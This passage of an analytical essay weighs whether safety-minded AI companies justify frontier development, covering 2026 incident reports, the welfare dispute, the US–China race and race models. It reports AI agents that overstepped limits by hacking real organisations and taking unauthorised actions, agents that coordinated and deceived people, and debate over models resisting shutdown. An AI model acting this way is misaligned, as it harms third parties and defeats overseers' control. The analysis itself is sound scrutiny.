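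Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left them connected. In August, Anthropic staff found a fourth case, from January, while collecting records for METR. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

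Anthropic's incidents were milder. Each involved a single copy of Claude that stuck to its assigned exercise, and the company found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide what had happened. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real. This looks like evidence that Anthropic's training works better than OpenAI's.

The fact that one model stopped its attack is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model usually went on attacking when Anthropic reran it, so the good outcome may have been luck. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it wasn't. When Anthropic later recreated that kind of situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this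 severe.

Anthropic also found out late, taking about seven months to notice the January case, and it announced the other three only after OpenAI's disclosure. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, meaning mistakes in the set-up, but later withdrew that judgement and wrote that Claude's reasoning had been biased and its behaviour reckless. Mistakes in the set-up can't explain a further case, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions that nobody had authorised.

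So neither company noticed in time, and neither had trained its models to behave well when the barriers failed. OpenAI's failure was clearly worse. But companies shouldn't be ranked by the number of incidents they report, because a company that never searches its records will have none to report. Amodei thinks all frontier companies should act as if the attack had happened to them, and he didn't use it to argue that OpenAI is careless.

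The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has found dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The incidents come from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their models. Microsoft did not take part, so its record can't be compared with theirs.

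### Two companies that disagree about care

So far, care has meant practices most people in the industry would recognise as careful, such as testing thoroughly and admitting mistakes. In September 2026 Suleyman attacked Anthropic over something more basic, the character it tries to give its model.

The dispute is about Claude's constitution, where Anthropic writes that it is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient" (a being whose interests matter morally) and that the question deserves caution. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, argues that training Claude on such passages teaches it that it may have rights, and that Claude then repeats the idea to users and developers, who may take it as a sign of an inner life. He is sure that AI systems are not conscious, and thinks that consciousness probably needs a living body.

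Suleyman's safety argument is that a system trained to think it has interests of its own may act to protect them. He asks readers to imagine that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also believed humans had unfairly imprisoned them. Such a system, he argues, might be impossible to control. He also objects to a passage that invites Claude to act as a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that he said in December that Microsoft would not adopt comparable welfare measures and that he would oppose them for as long as he held his job.

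Anthropic wants Claude to hold good values as its own. Claude's constitution, as quoted in *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, encourages Claude to hold its values because it cares about them, not out of pressure or fear. The safety case is easiest to see in Anthropic's account of its incidents, where the company writes that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of defence fail. An agent that only follows rules has little to guide it in a situation the rules don't cover. Under the constitution, Claude may refuse a task as a conscientious objector, but it should not lie, sabotage work or resist being shut down, and for now it should put human oversight ahead of its other values.

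The incidents give a little evidence on both sides. As far as Suleyman suggests, OpenAI's agents did not believe they had any rights, yet they coordinated, deceived people and sacrificed themselves, so agents can escape control for other reasons. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that Claude was trying to evade oversight or pursue its own aims, which is what Suleyman fears. But Claude's good values did not stop it from attacking real organisations. Suleyman worries mostly about more capable systems, and four incidents with today's models can't settle whether he is right.

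Suleyman has a commercial interest, since he would like Microsoft to stop paying for Claude. But Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic and would lose money if his warning frightened customers away. Neither interest shows whether he is right.

The disagreement over what makes AI safe makes it harder to establish that a company is more careful than the one that would replace it. A company can test often and report honestly and still be wrong about what makes AI safe. If Suleyman is right about Claude, Anthropic could be building the more dangerous model despite its high marks for transparency and governance. If Anthropic is right, Microsoft's obedient models may fail badly in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. Each company could sincerely claim to be more careful by its own standard. To use the premise, a company has to show that it works hard at safety and also that its idea of safety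 is correct, which is much harder to show.

### What outside inspectors can check

Part of this dispute is factual, and inspectors could settle it. Suleyman's claim implies that Claude should resist correction more often than models trained without such passages. Inspectors with access to both Claude and Microsoft's models could put them in the same test situations, tell them they are about to be shut down or retrained, and count how often each tries to prevent it. A large difference in either direction would matter a great deal to the argument. The results would be less informative about much more capable future systems, and they would not show whether Claude is conscious.

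Inspectors can also check whether a company applies its own rules strictly. In August, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from AI-automated research was low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the models of mid-July, but METR's staff thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have made that judgement without access to the company's private data.

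Companies still control much of what the public learns. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the same report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication and removed nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's own document. About two weeks later, METR had much better access and less freedom to publish its evidence. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. That may well be true, and a company worried about the race ought to care about it, but the deletions also protect its commercial secrets, and readers can't tell how much each motive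 counted.

Critics quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspect that the two companies want to set the terms of their own oversight. METR's reviews partly address this suspicion, since METR has published a disagreement with Anthropic and disclosed how much the company removed. But inspecting one company can't show that it is more careful than the one that would replace it. Inspectors would need similar access to OpenAI, where several have now begun work, and to Microsoft. Microsoft's framework provides for outside evaluations, but the company's own experts decide when to bring outsiders in, and sometimes let them review only tests that Microsoft has already run.

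## Rival states and the case about China

The companies most likely to take over Anthropic's work are American, and Congress could regulate all of them. Many defenders of the frontier companies therefore base their case on competition from China rather than from other American companies. They say that if careful developers in the democracies hold back, an authoritarian country will lead.

### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

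Amodei (2026) made this case at length in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects AI to become something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields. Today's autocrats depend on police officers, censors and soldiers, some of whom refuse the worst orders, and Amodei fears that AI systems would not. He also fears that a government could turn those systems on other countries, which could not defend themselves without comparable AI. Nuclear weapons might not deter such a government, since AI could help it find submarines or attack the satellites that warn of a launch.

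He concludes that democracies can't stop building powerful AI. If one company does not build it, he writes, others will do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thinks democracies could achieve only "a slight moderation" of the pace, by denying China advanced chips for a few years and using the time they gain to build more carefully.

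In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* added a plan for a coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips, withhold them from adversaries, adopt compatible safety rules and help defend each other. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". That description fits the plan's chip policy, but Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join the coalition.

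### Microsoft's case for American exports

Microsoft's argument about China is more commercial. In May 2025, its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race that the outcome would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He cited the precedent of Huawei, the Chinese company whose 5G equipment many countries installed early and then found hard to replace. He also asked the government to drop a Biden administration rule that capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy, but to keep the rule's security conditions. The Trump administration withdrew the rule within days.

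Smith's argument is about market share and has little to do with how carefully companies develop AI. It gives Microsoft a reason to sell American AI abroad, which the company was already doing with OpenAI's models. When he testified, Microsoft's contract still barred it from building its own frontier models. His argument didn't depend on Microsoft building them, so it doesn't justify the company's later decision to do so.

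Anthropic and Microsoft also want different things from export policy. Amodei wants to keep chips scarce outside a trusted circle, while Smith wants American chips and data centres in as many countries as possible before Chinese ones arrive. Microsoft earns money from every foreign data centre it opens. The two positions still overlap, since Smith did not ask to sell advanced chips to China and Anthropic supports exporting American AI to friendly countries.

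### Carelessness and domination

People who warn about China usually fear both that Chinese developers would be careless and that the Chinese government would use AI to dominate. Both fears appear in Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026.

As evidence of carelessness, Anthropic reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When American government testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Chinese companies also often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

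American companies look more careful on average. But an American lead would include xAI, which scored below two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, in the July 2026 safety index. The worst known loss of control that year also happened at an American company, OpenAI.

The fear of domination would remain even if Chinese laboratories were the most careful in the world. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and the state has used facial recognition and mass data collection to police minorities in Xinjiang.

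These fears lead to different policies toward Chinese developers. Someone worried about carelessness should want Anthropic to share its safety techniques with them, because an AI system that escapes in Shanghai endangers Californians too, but someone worried about domination has reason to hesitate, because a technique that makes a model obey its makers would also make a Chinese model obey the Communist Party. A treaty on carelessness would also be easier to reach, because neither the American nor the Chinese government wants to lose control of its own AI systems.

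### What Chinese authorities say about AI risk

Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks and challenges. He called for laws, risk monitoring and emergency plans to keep it safe and controllable, and also urged the country to master advanced chips independently. In July, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. In September, a national standards committee issued version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which treats loss of human control as a risk that developers should guard against. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger risk assessment and safety supervision of AI.

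Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment, much of which concerns forbidden political content, before offering many chatbots to the public. Chinese officials can therefore hold back a model, but they have used that power mainly to control speech. According to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), by September 2026 the United States and China were both voicing concern about the technology while racing to build more powerful models.

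Official statements are weak evidence that Chinese laboratories are careful, but somewhat better evidence against Amodei's claim that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" if the democracies stopped. He is predicting how Beijing would respond to an offer of mutual restraint, which the American government has shown little interest in making.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually state the gap in months. They give many models the same tests and combine each model's results into one score. Then they look up when an American model first reached the score that the best Chinese model has now.

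Companies release models only every few months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. Suppose a Chinese model released in October scores 150, and American models scored 145 in January and 155 in April. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model and six if measured from the April model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 recommends fitting a smooth line through each country's results and comparing the lines, to avoid choosing between the two models.

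Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry*.

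The gap looks small in percentage terms. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of about 3% and called it the lowest on record. These figures are consistent with the estimates in months, because leading models can score close together even when each small improvement took months of work.

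Whether American models lead also depends on the task. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Those results came from Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. A week later, the government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results don't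 show which country's models refuse more often.

All these measurements cover only models that the testers can use, and companies finish models before they release them. Anthropic says a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at hacking about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos in-house. The lag was four months if counted from June, when the public first got a model of that class. The eight-month lag matters more to a government that fears a surprise.

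A lag of four to nine months fits most of this evidence, and it may be growing. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that American companies now use AI to speed up their research, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave nine months as the upper end in late November.

People disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. If AI soon speeds up its own development, as Amodei expects, a short lead could grow into a decisive one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, doubts this. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies, and that China is slow to adopt what it invents. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He thinks having the best model in a given month matters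 much less than putting AI to good use over the next ten years. However, none of the technologies in his historical examples helped to design its successor, so they can't settle the question.

### Whose lead it is

Even if all of Amodei's fears about China are justified, the case for any particular company depends on how much the national lead would shrink without it. If the best American model is eight months ahead of the best Chinese one, and the second-best American company is a month behind the first, the leader's departure would cut the national lead to about seven months. The lead might shrink by less than that, since the leader's researchers would join other American companies.

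Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast", which makes his case about China harder to defend. If he is right, Anthropic's departure would barely set back the democracies in their contest with China. Anthropic matters to that contest if it is hard to replace, but that would undermine the premise that others would soon take its place.

The national lead also can't justify several American companies racing each other. A seven-month lead would leave time for a good deal of testing, but no company can use that time alone. A company that held a model back for three months would still be ahead of DeepSeek but would have lost customers to OpenAI or Google. Each company therefore releases as fast as its American rivals force it to, whether China is two or twelve months behind.

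Amodei told ChinaTalk that he supports export controls partly because he worries about an AI race. He said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead and nothing would hold them back. American companies are in that position with each other now, since they are much closer to one another than to DeepSeek.

In January Amodei acknowledged the domestic problem and proposed a common legal framework for companies in the democracies. That is the right kind of answer, because a law that delayed every American company equally would let them use their lead over China to slow down together. Congress has not passed such a law, and the argument about China makes it harder to pass. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Ryan Hass points out that the Trump administration often cites the race to explain why it limits regulation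 of AI companies. When Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, President Trump answered that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised Trump's instinct and called slowing down "painful self-sabotage". Making an American pause depend on China's conduct has the same weakness, since anyone who opposes the pause can cite China as a reason to continue.

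Defenders of the companies can reply that a secure lead needs several strong firms. One company might choose the wrong technical approach or suffer a disastrous leak, and a country with a single frontier developer would have no other to rely on. A sole leader would also hold a worrying amount of power, and Amodei ranks AI companies among the actors to fear. This is a good argument for having two or three such firms but a weak one for adding a fifth or sixth, which was roughly Microsoft's position when it announced its superintelligence team.

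### Chips

Export controls are the best-developed answer to the objection that the American lead over China is too short to allow a slowdown for safety. Advanced AI needs enormous numbers of chips, and American companies and their allies design and make nearly all the best ones. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The company hopes that tighter controls could extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months by 2028.

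The American lead over China has averaged seven months during years of chip export controls, which critics could take as a sign that the controls do little. Anthropic blames loopholes. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Chinese companies can legally rent American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Nobody knows what the lead would have been without the controls, so the evidence for their effect is mainly the complaints of Chinese executives, several of whom name the shortage of chips as their biggest constraint.

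Ding worries that the controls may hurry China into building its own chip industry, which later controls could not touch. They also damage the relations that a safety agreement would need. And they may waste a tool for enforcing one, since chips that could report how their owners use them would help inspectors only where China had installed them. Anthropic answers the first point by noting that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. It has less of an answer to the concerns about a safety agreement, though it says it favours talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go better when America is far ahead.

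If export controls work, they weaken the case for safety-minded companies to build frontier AI. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Governments control that access, and an organisation that had never trained a model could urge them to restrict it. Anthropic's position as a frontier company may be why senators listen to it, but Amodei wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected its proposals on chips.

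Frontier companies may even shorten the American lead. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one, and accuses them of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers. If so, every stronger model that an American company sells also helps its Chinese rivals improve theirs. Ding doubts that distillation matters as much as Anthropic claims. If he is right, selling stronger models does little to shorten the lead, but one of Anthropic's main explanations for the short gap is also weak.

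### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think American companies have helped create the danger they warn about. In early 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts this and similar campaigns, including an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Both men's companies stood to gain if Washington agreed with them.

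International relations scholars call this problem the security dilemma. One country's defensive steps look like threats to another, which arms in response and seems to confirm the first country's fear. It is one of Glover's spirals, with governments in place of currency sellers. When American officials talk of winning an arms race and cut off chip exports to China, Chinese planners who doubted that AI was urgent have a reason to change their minds.

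American rhetoric did not create the rivalry by itself, since Beijing began spending so early, but it can still change what the rivalry is about. Anthropic notes that Beijing gives high priority to using AI throughout its economy, and a country with that aim might be content to stay a few months behind the frontier. Chinese leaders would have much less reason to accept that position if American rhetoric persuaded them that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the others.

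### Repression at home and conduct abroad

Amodei's fear of the Chinese government rests largely on how it rules at home. Critics answer that domestic repression doesn't show that its AI would threaten other countries. That would take evidence of aggression abroad, they argue, and some democracies have a long record of that too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but rejects the adversarial framing. He writes that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others would presumably be the United States.

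Anthropic cites some evidence about China's conduct abroad, namely its hacking of foreign governments and companies and its sales of surveillance technology to other autocrats. Taiwan, which Amodei wants to help defend against cyberattacks, has reason to find this evidence persuasive. But it supports worries about espionage and the safety of China's neighbours more firmly than Amodei's fear of a "global totalitarian dictatorship", which he bases on what powerful AI would make possible.

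An American lead would also do little for the people the Chinese state already represses. Even in Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, in which policymakers take its advice, China gets the same capabilities in 2029 or 2030. The delay would give democracies time to write rules and strengthen their own defences, but people in Xinjiang would face the same surveillance a year or two later.

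## Does one more careful company speed up the race?

The speed premise is that a careful company reduces danger by more than it increases it by making its rivals move faster. A short formula gives the condition under which this is true.

### The break-even formula

Let *q* be the chance of disaster if one of the other companies leads, *c* the chance of disaster if the careful company leads, and *w* the chance that the careful company leads. Let *d* be the increase in the chance of disaster, in percentage points, that its entry causes by hurrying everyone.

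If the company stays out, the risk is *q*. If it enters, the risk becomes *c* with probability *w* and stays at *q* otherwise, and entry adds *d* in both cases:

Risk with entry = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*q* + *d* = *q* − *w*(*q* − *c*) + *d*

This is lower than *q* only if

*w*(*q* − *c*) > *d*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *q* is 20%, *c* is 10% and *w* is 25%. The company would cut the risk by ten points if it led, but it has only a one in four chance of leading, so the expected gain is 2.5 points. Entry helps only if *d* is below 2.5 points. If hurrying the others adds three points, the total risk rises from 20% to 20.5%, even though the company is twice as safe as its rivals.

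The gain depends as much on *w* as on *q* − *c*, the difference in care that defenders of careful companies tend to talk about. A late starter with a 5% chance of leading would gain only half a point from the same difference. It could raise *w* by moving faster, but that would also raise *d*, and probably *c*, since a company in a hurry has less time to test. If *c* rose from 10% to 15%, the original gain would fall by half. The formula also treats the other companies' choices as fixed, though several of them may be using it at once.

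Influence needs a term of its own. Let *i* be the number of points by which the company's example, research and lobbying lower the risk when a rival leads. This benefit counts only when the company loses, so the condition becomes

*w*(*q* − *c*) + (1 − *w*)*i* > *d*

If *i* is two points, influence adds 75% of two, or 1.5, and the company can justify adding up to four points of danger. For the late starter, influence is worth 1.9 points and leading only half a point. So a company that will probably lose has to justify itself mainly by its influence. But *i* can also be negative, if rivals respond to a new competitor by cutting their safety work.

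### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known attempt to model how competitors respond to each other. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

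The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, and this helps more when µ is small, because skimping on safety then counts for more than ability. But it also makes disaster a little more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when every team chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if this is above 1.

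Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting µ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
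| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

More teams make disaster more likely and less hostility makes it less likely, as most people would expect. (When each team knows only its own ability and ability counts for a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk slightly, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team that took chances.)

Surprisingly, it is dangerous for teams to know each other's abilities. The strongest team can then be careful only up to the point where the runner-up could overtake it by taking more risk. A team that is far ahead can be very careful and still win, but one with a close rival has to give up most of its safety precautions to stay in front. This is a problem for a company that wants to be at the frontier for safety's sake, because a strong newcomer is likely to narrow the gap at the top.

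The model can't settle the speed premise, though, because it doesn't include a careful company. Its teams differ only in ability, so a newcomer can add danger but can't be safer than the team it beats. Other simplifications also matter. The model assumes that even the smallest lead wins everything, that only the winner can cause a disaster, that teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, and that there is no regulator. Armstrong and colleagues suggested several refinements, such as letting the level of hostility vary between teams.

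### What later models change

Economists have since relaxed most of these assumptions, and they disagree about whether an extra competitor makes things worse.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest safety restrictions any player chooses. A player with stricter restrictions than the others can therefore relax them to match, improving its chances of winning without adding danger. So all players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win. In the break-even formula, *q* − *c* falls to zero because the careful company is now as reckless as the others.

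Yet in Polborn's model, a race among three competitors is safer than a race between two, as long as every player cares much less about winning than about avoiding catastrophe. With more rivals, a small relaxation of safety is less likely to decide who wins, so each player is less tempted to relax it. A newcomer would lower the risk in this model because it adds a competitor, not because it is careful.

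Polborn later co-wrote a paper with the opposite result, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, companies must divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each additional company leads all of them to spend more on speed. Past a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hit them whether they raced or not.

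Their model still leaves two ways for a careful company to help. A publicly funded project that puts safety first can lower the risk in some conditions. Also, if one company can convince the others that it will move cautiously, they should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A company that says it must stay at the frontier can't easily make that commitment.

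In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the effect of extra companies. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it outperforms top human experts in every field. Identical companies choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Each gains commercially by finishing sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds.

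| Companies | Computing spent on more capable models | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan chose the numbers for three companies as a scenario, not a prediction, and took the 75% from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They still show how much the timing of entry can matter. The third company adds 22 points of risk, but by the break-even formula, even a perfectly safe third company that led a third of the time would remove only about 18. The fourth adds six points, which a company that led a quarter of the time could offset by bringing the risk down to about 50% when it led.

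In the model, a fifth company doesn't speed up the race, because the other four already spend as much on speed as the model allows. That would help the case for Microsoft, a late entrant, but it depends on the assumption that total danger at a given pace doesn't rise with the number of companies. When Gan dropped that assumption and let each company's system add its own danger, the risk rose with each entrant in all the cases tested, up to five companies.

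Gan also modeled the effect of one company's restraint. If one of three companies nearly stops capability research, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three to the same pace would cut it to 6%. In this model, one company's caution does slow its rivals, but it reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

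Later work has also weakened the finding that knowing rivals' abilities is dangerous. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that this knowledge can raise or lower risk. Competitors who learn they are far apart can relax, while those who learn they are close race harder. The second effect is strongest when a tiny lead decides the race, as it does in the 2013 model.

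Knowledge also helps more when companies can respond to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would each prefer to stop if the other did. If each takes too long to notice that the other has stopped, neither has a reason to stop first, and both may race until disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets companies speed up and slow down as often as they like. They always race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, and in between either can happen. Hiding new AI models for a time before release makes holding back harder, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

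These results support the outside inspections that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to allow. They also suggest that a company could do a good deal for safety by being open to scrutiny, even if it isn't leading the race.

An experiment suggests that a careful company could make a rival less careful by overtaking it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The safe choice moved a player forward one step, while the unsafe choice moved them one and a half and paid more immediately. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize but risked a setback. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. However, they were competing for small sums, and the setback threatened only the winners, whereas an AI disaster would also harm those who lost.

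### Whether careful companies have hurried others

Some of Anthropic's founders had already sped up the field while at OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit whose founders also worried about AI's risks. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, Dario Amodei argued after GPT-2 that the company should build a much larger model as fast as possible but delay its release, so that its lead would leave time for safety work. He wanted to use ten thousand of the best available chips at once, when most researchers considered a few dozen a lot.

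The result was GPT-3, but OpenAI's lead did not last. After OpenAI offered GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, DeepMind moved resources into large language models, and researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers to do the same. Hao concludes that no other company would have spent so much on scaling at that point. If she is right, the replacement premise was false in 2019, though it looks fairly strong for Anthropic now. The future Anthropic founders shared responsibility with others at OpenAI. Alec Radford had started the GPT work, and Altman and other leaders also wanted to scale it up.

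Most managers elsewhere held back until ChatGPT came out. Its release is also the best-known case in which Anthropic may have hurried a rival. OpenAI told its staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within two weeks, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. The staff had been expecting to release GPT-4 early the next year. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was building a chatbot. If the report is right, Anthropic sped up the race even though it was deliberately holding its chatbot back.

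Forbes, as quoted by Willison (2025), reported instead that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot to work on more specialised tools. It returned to the chatbot in November because those tools had failed to catch on inside the company and products such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were stirring up the industry. Both accounts could be partly true, in which case nobody can say how many weeks Anthropic was responsible for.

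ChatGPT's release probably pushed other companies to release their own products, according to AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. Microsoft, as OpenAI's backer, helped create that pressure. Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. It also merged its two AI research groups.

Companies also speed each other up unintentionally. Lawfare points out that a leader's progress often helps its competitors catch up, since they learn which methods work. Anthropic, for example, has complained that Chinese laboratories train their models on Claude's answers. So a company can add to *d* by succeeding, even if no rival feels threatened.

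There is less evidence about Anthropic's effect on its rivals in 2026. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic's own pace counts toward *d* only to the extent that other companies speed up in response or the hurry makes Anthropic's models more dangerous.

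### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

In Anthropic's first few years, some of its supporters thought it would keep *d* small by building strong models for research but releasing nothing better than what its competitors were already selling. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood this to be the company's policy. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, discussed it at length with Amodei in October 2022 and got the impression that Anthropic would always wait for someone else to move first.

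The first two versions of Claude fitted that description. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. After that, new Claude models often advanced the frontier. Some Anthropic employees have since said that the company never explicitly committed to staying behind and was only trying to do so at the time.

By releasing Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic showed that it was no longer following any such policy, whatever the policy's status had been. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic broke a promise. No written version has come to light, and the company's public statement in 2023 described what it had done with the first Claude and made no promise about later ones. But two well-informed people came away with the same belief, so it is unlikely that one of them misheard. Amodei may have been describing a plan that he later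 changed, or he may have left a reassuring impression uncorrected. Either way, Anthropic did not publicly announce that its approach had changed, which counts against the care premise because the public has to rely on the company's word about much of its safety work.

Supporters of the change argue that a company behind the frontier has no influence. Customers and recruits go elsewhere, governments stop consulting it, and its research covers models nobody uses any more. This is partly right, since Mythos gave cyber defenders a head start.

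But Anthropic's influence doesn't fit the defence very well. In 2023, OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, even though Claude was still behind GPT-4. The next year, Claude 3 Opus put Anthropic at the frontier, but by Amodei's account the company was still too small to save California's AI safety bill. Size and good ideas seem to have mattered at least as much as having the best model.

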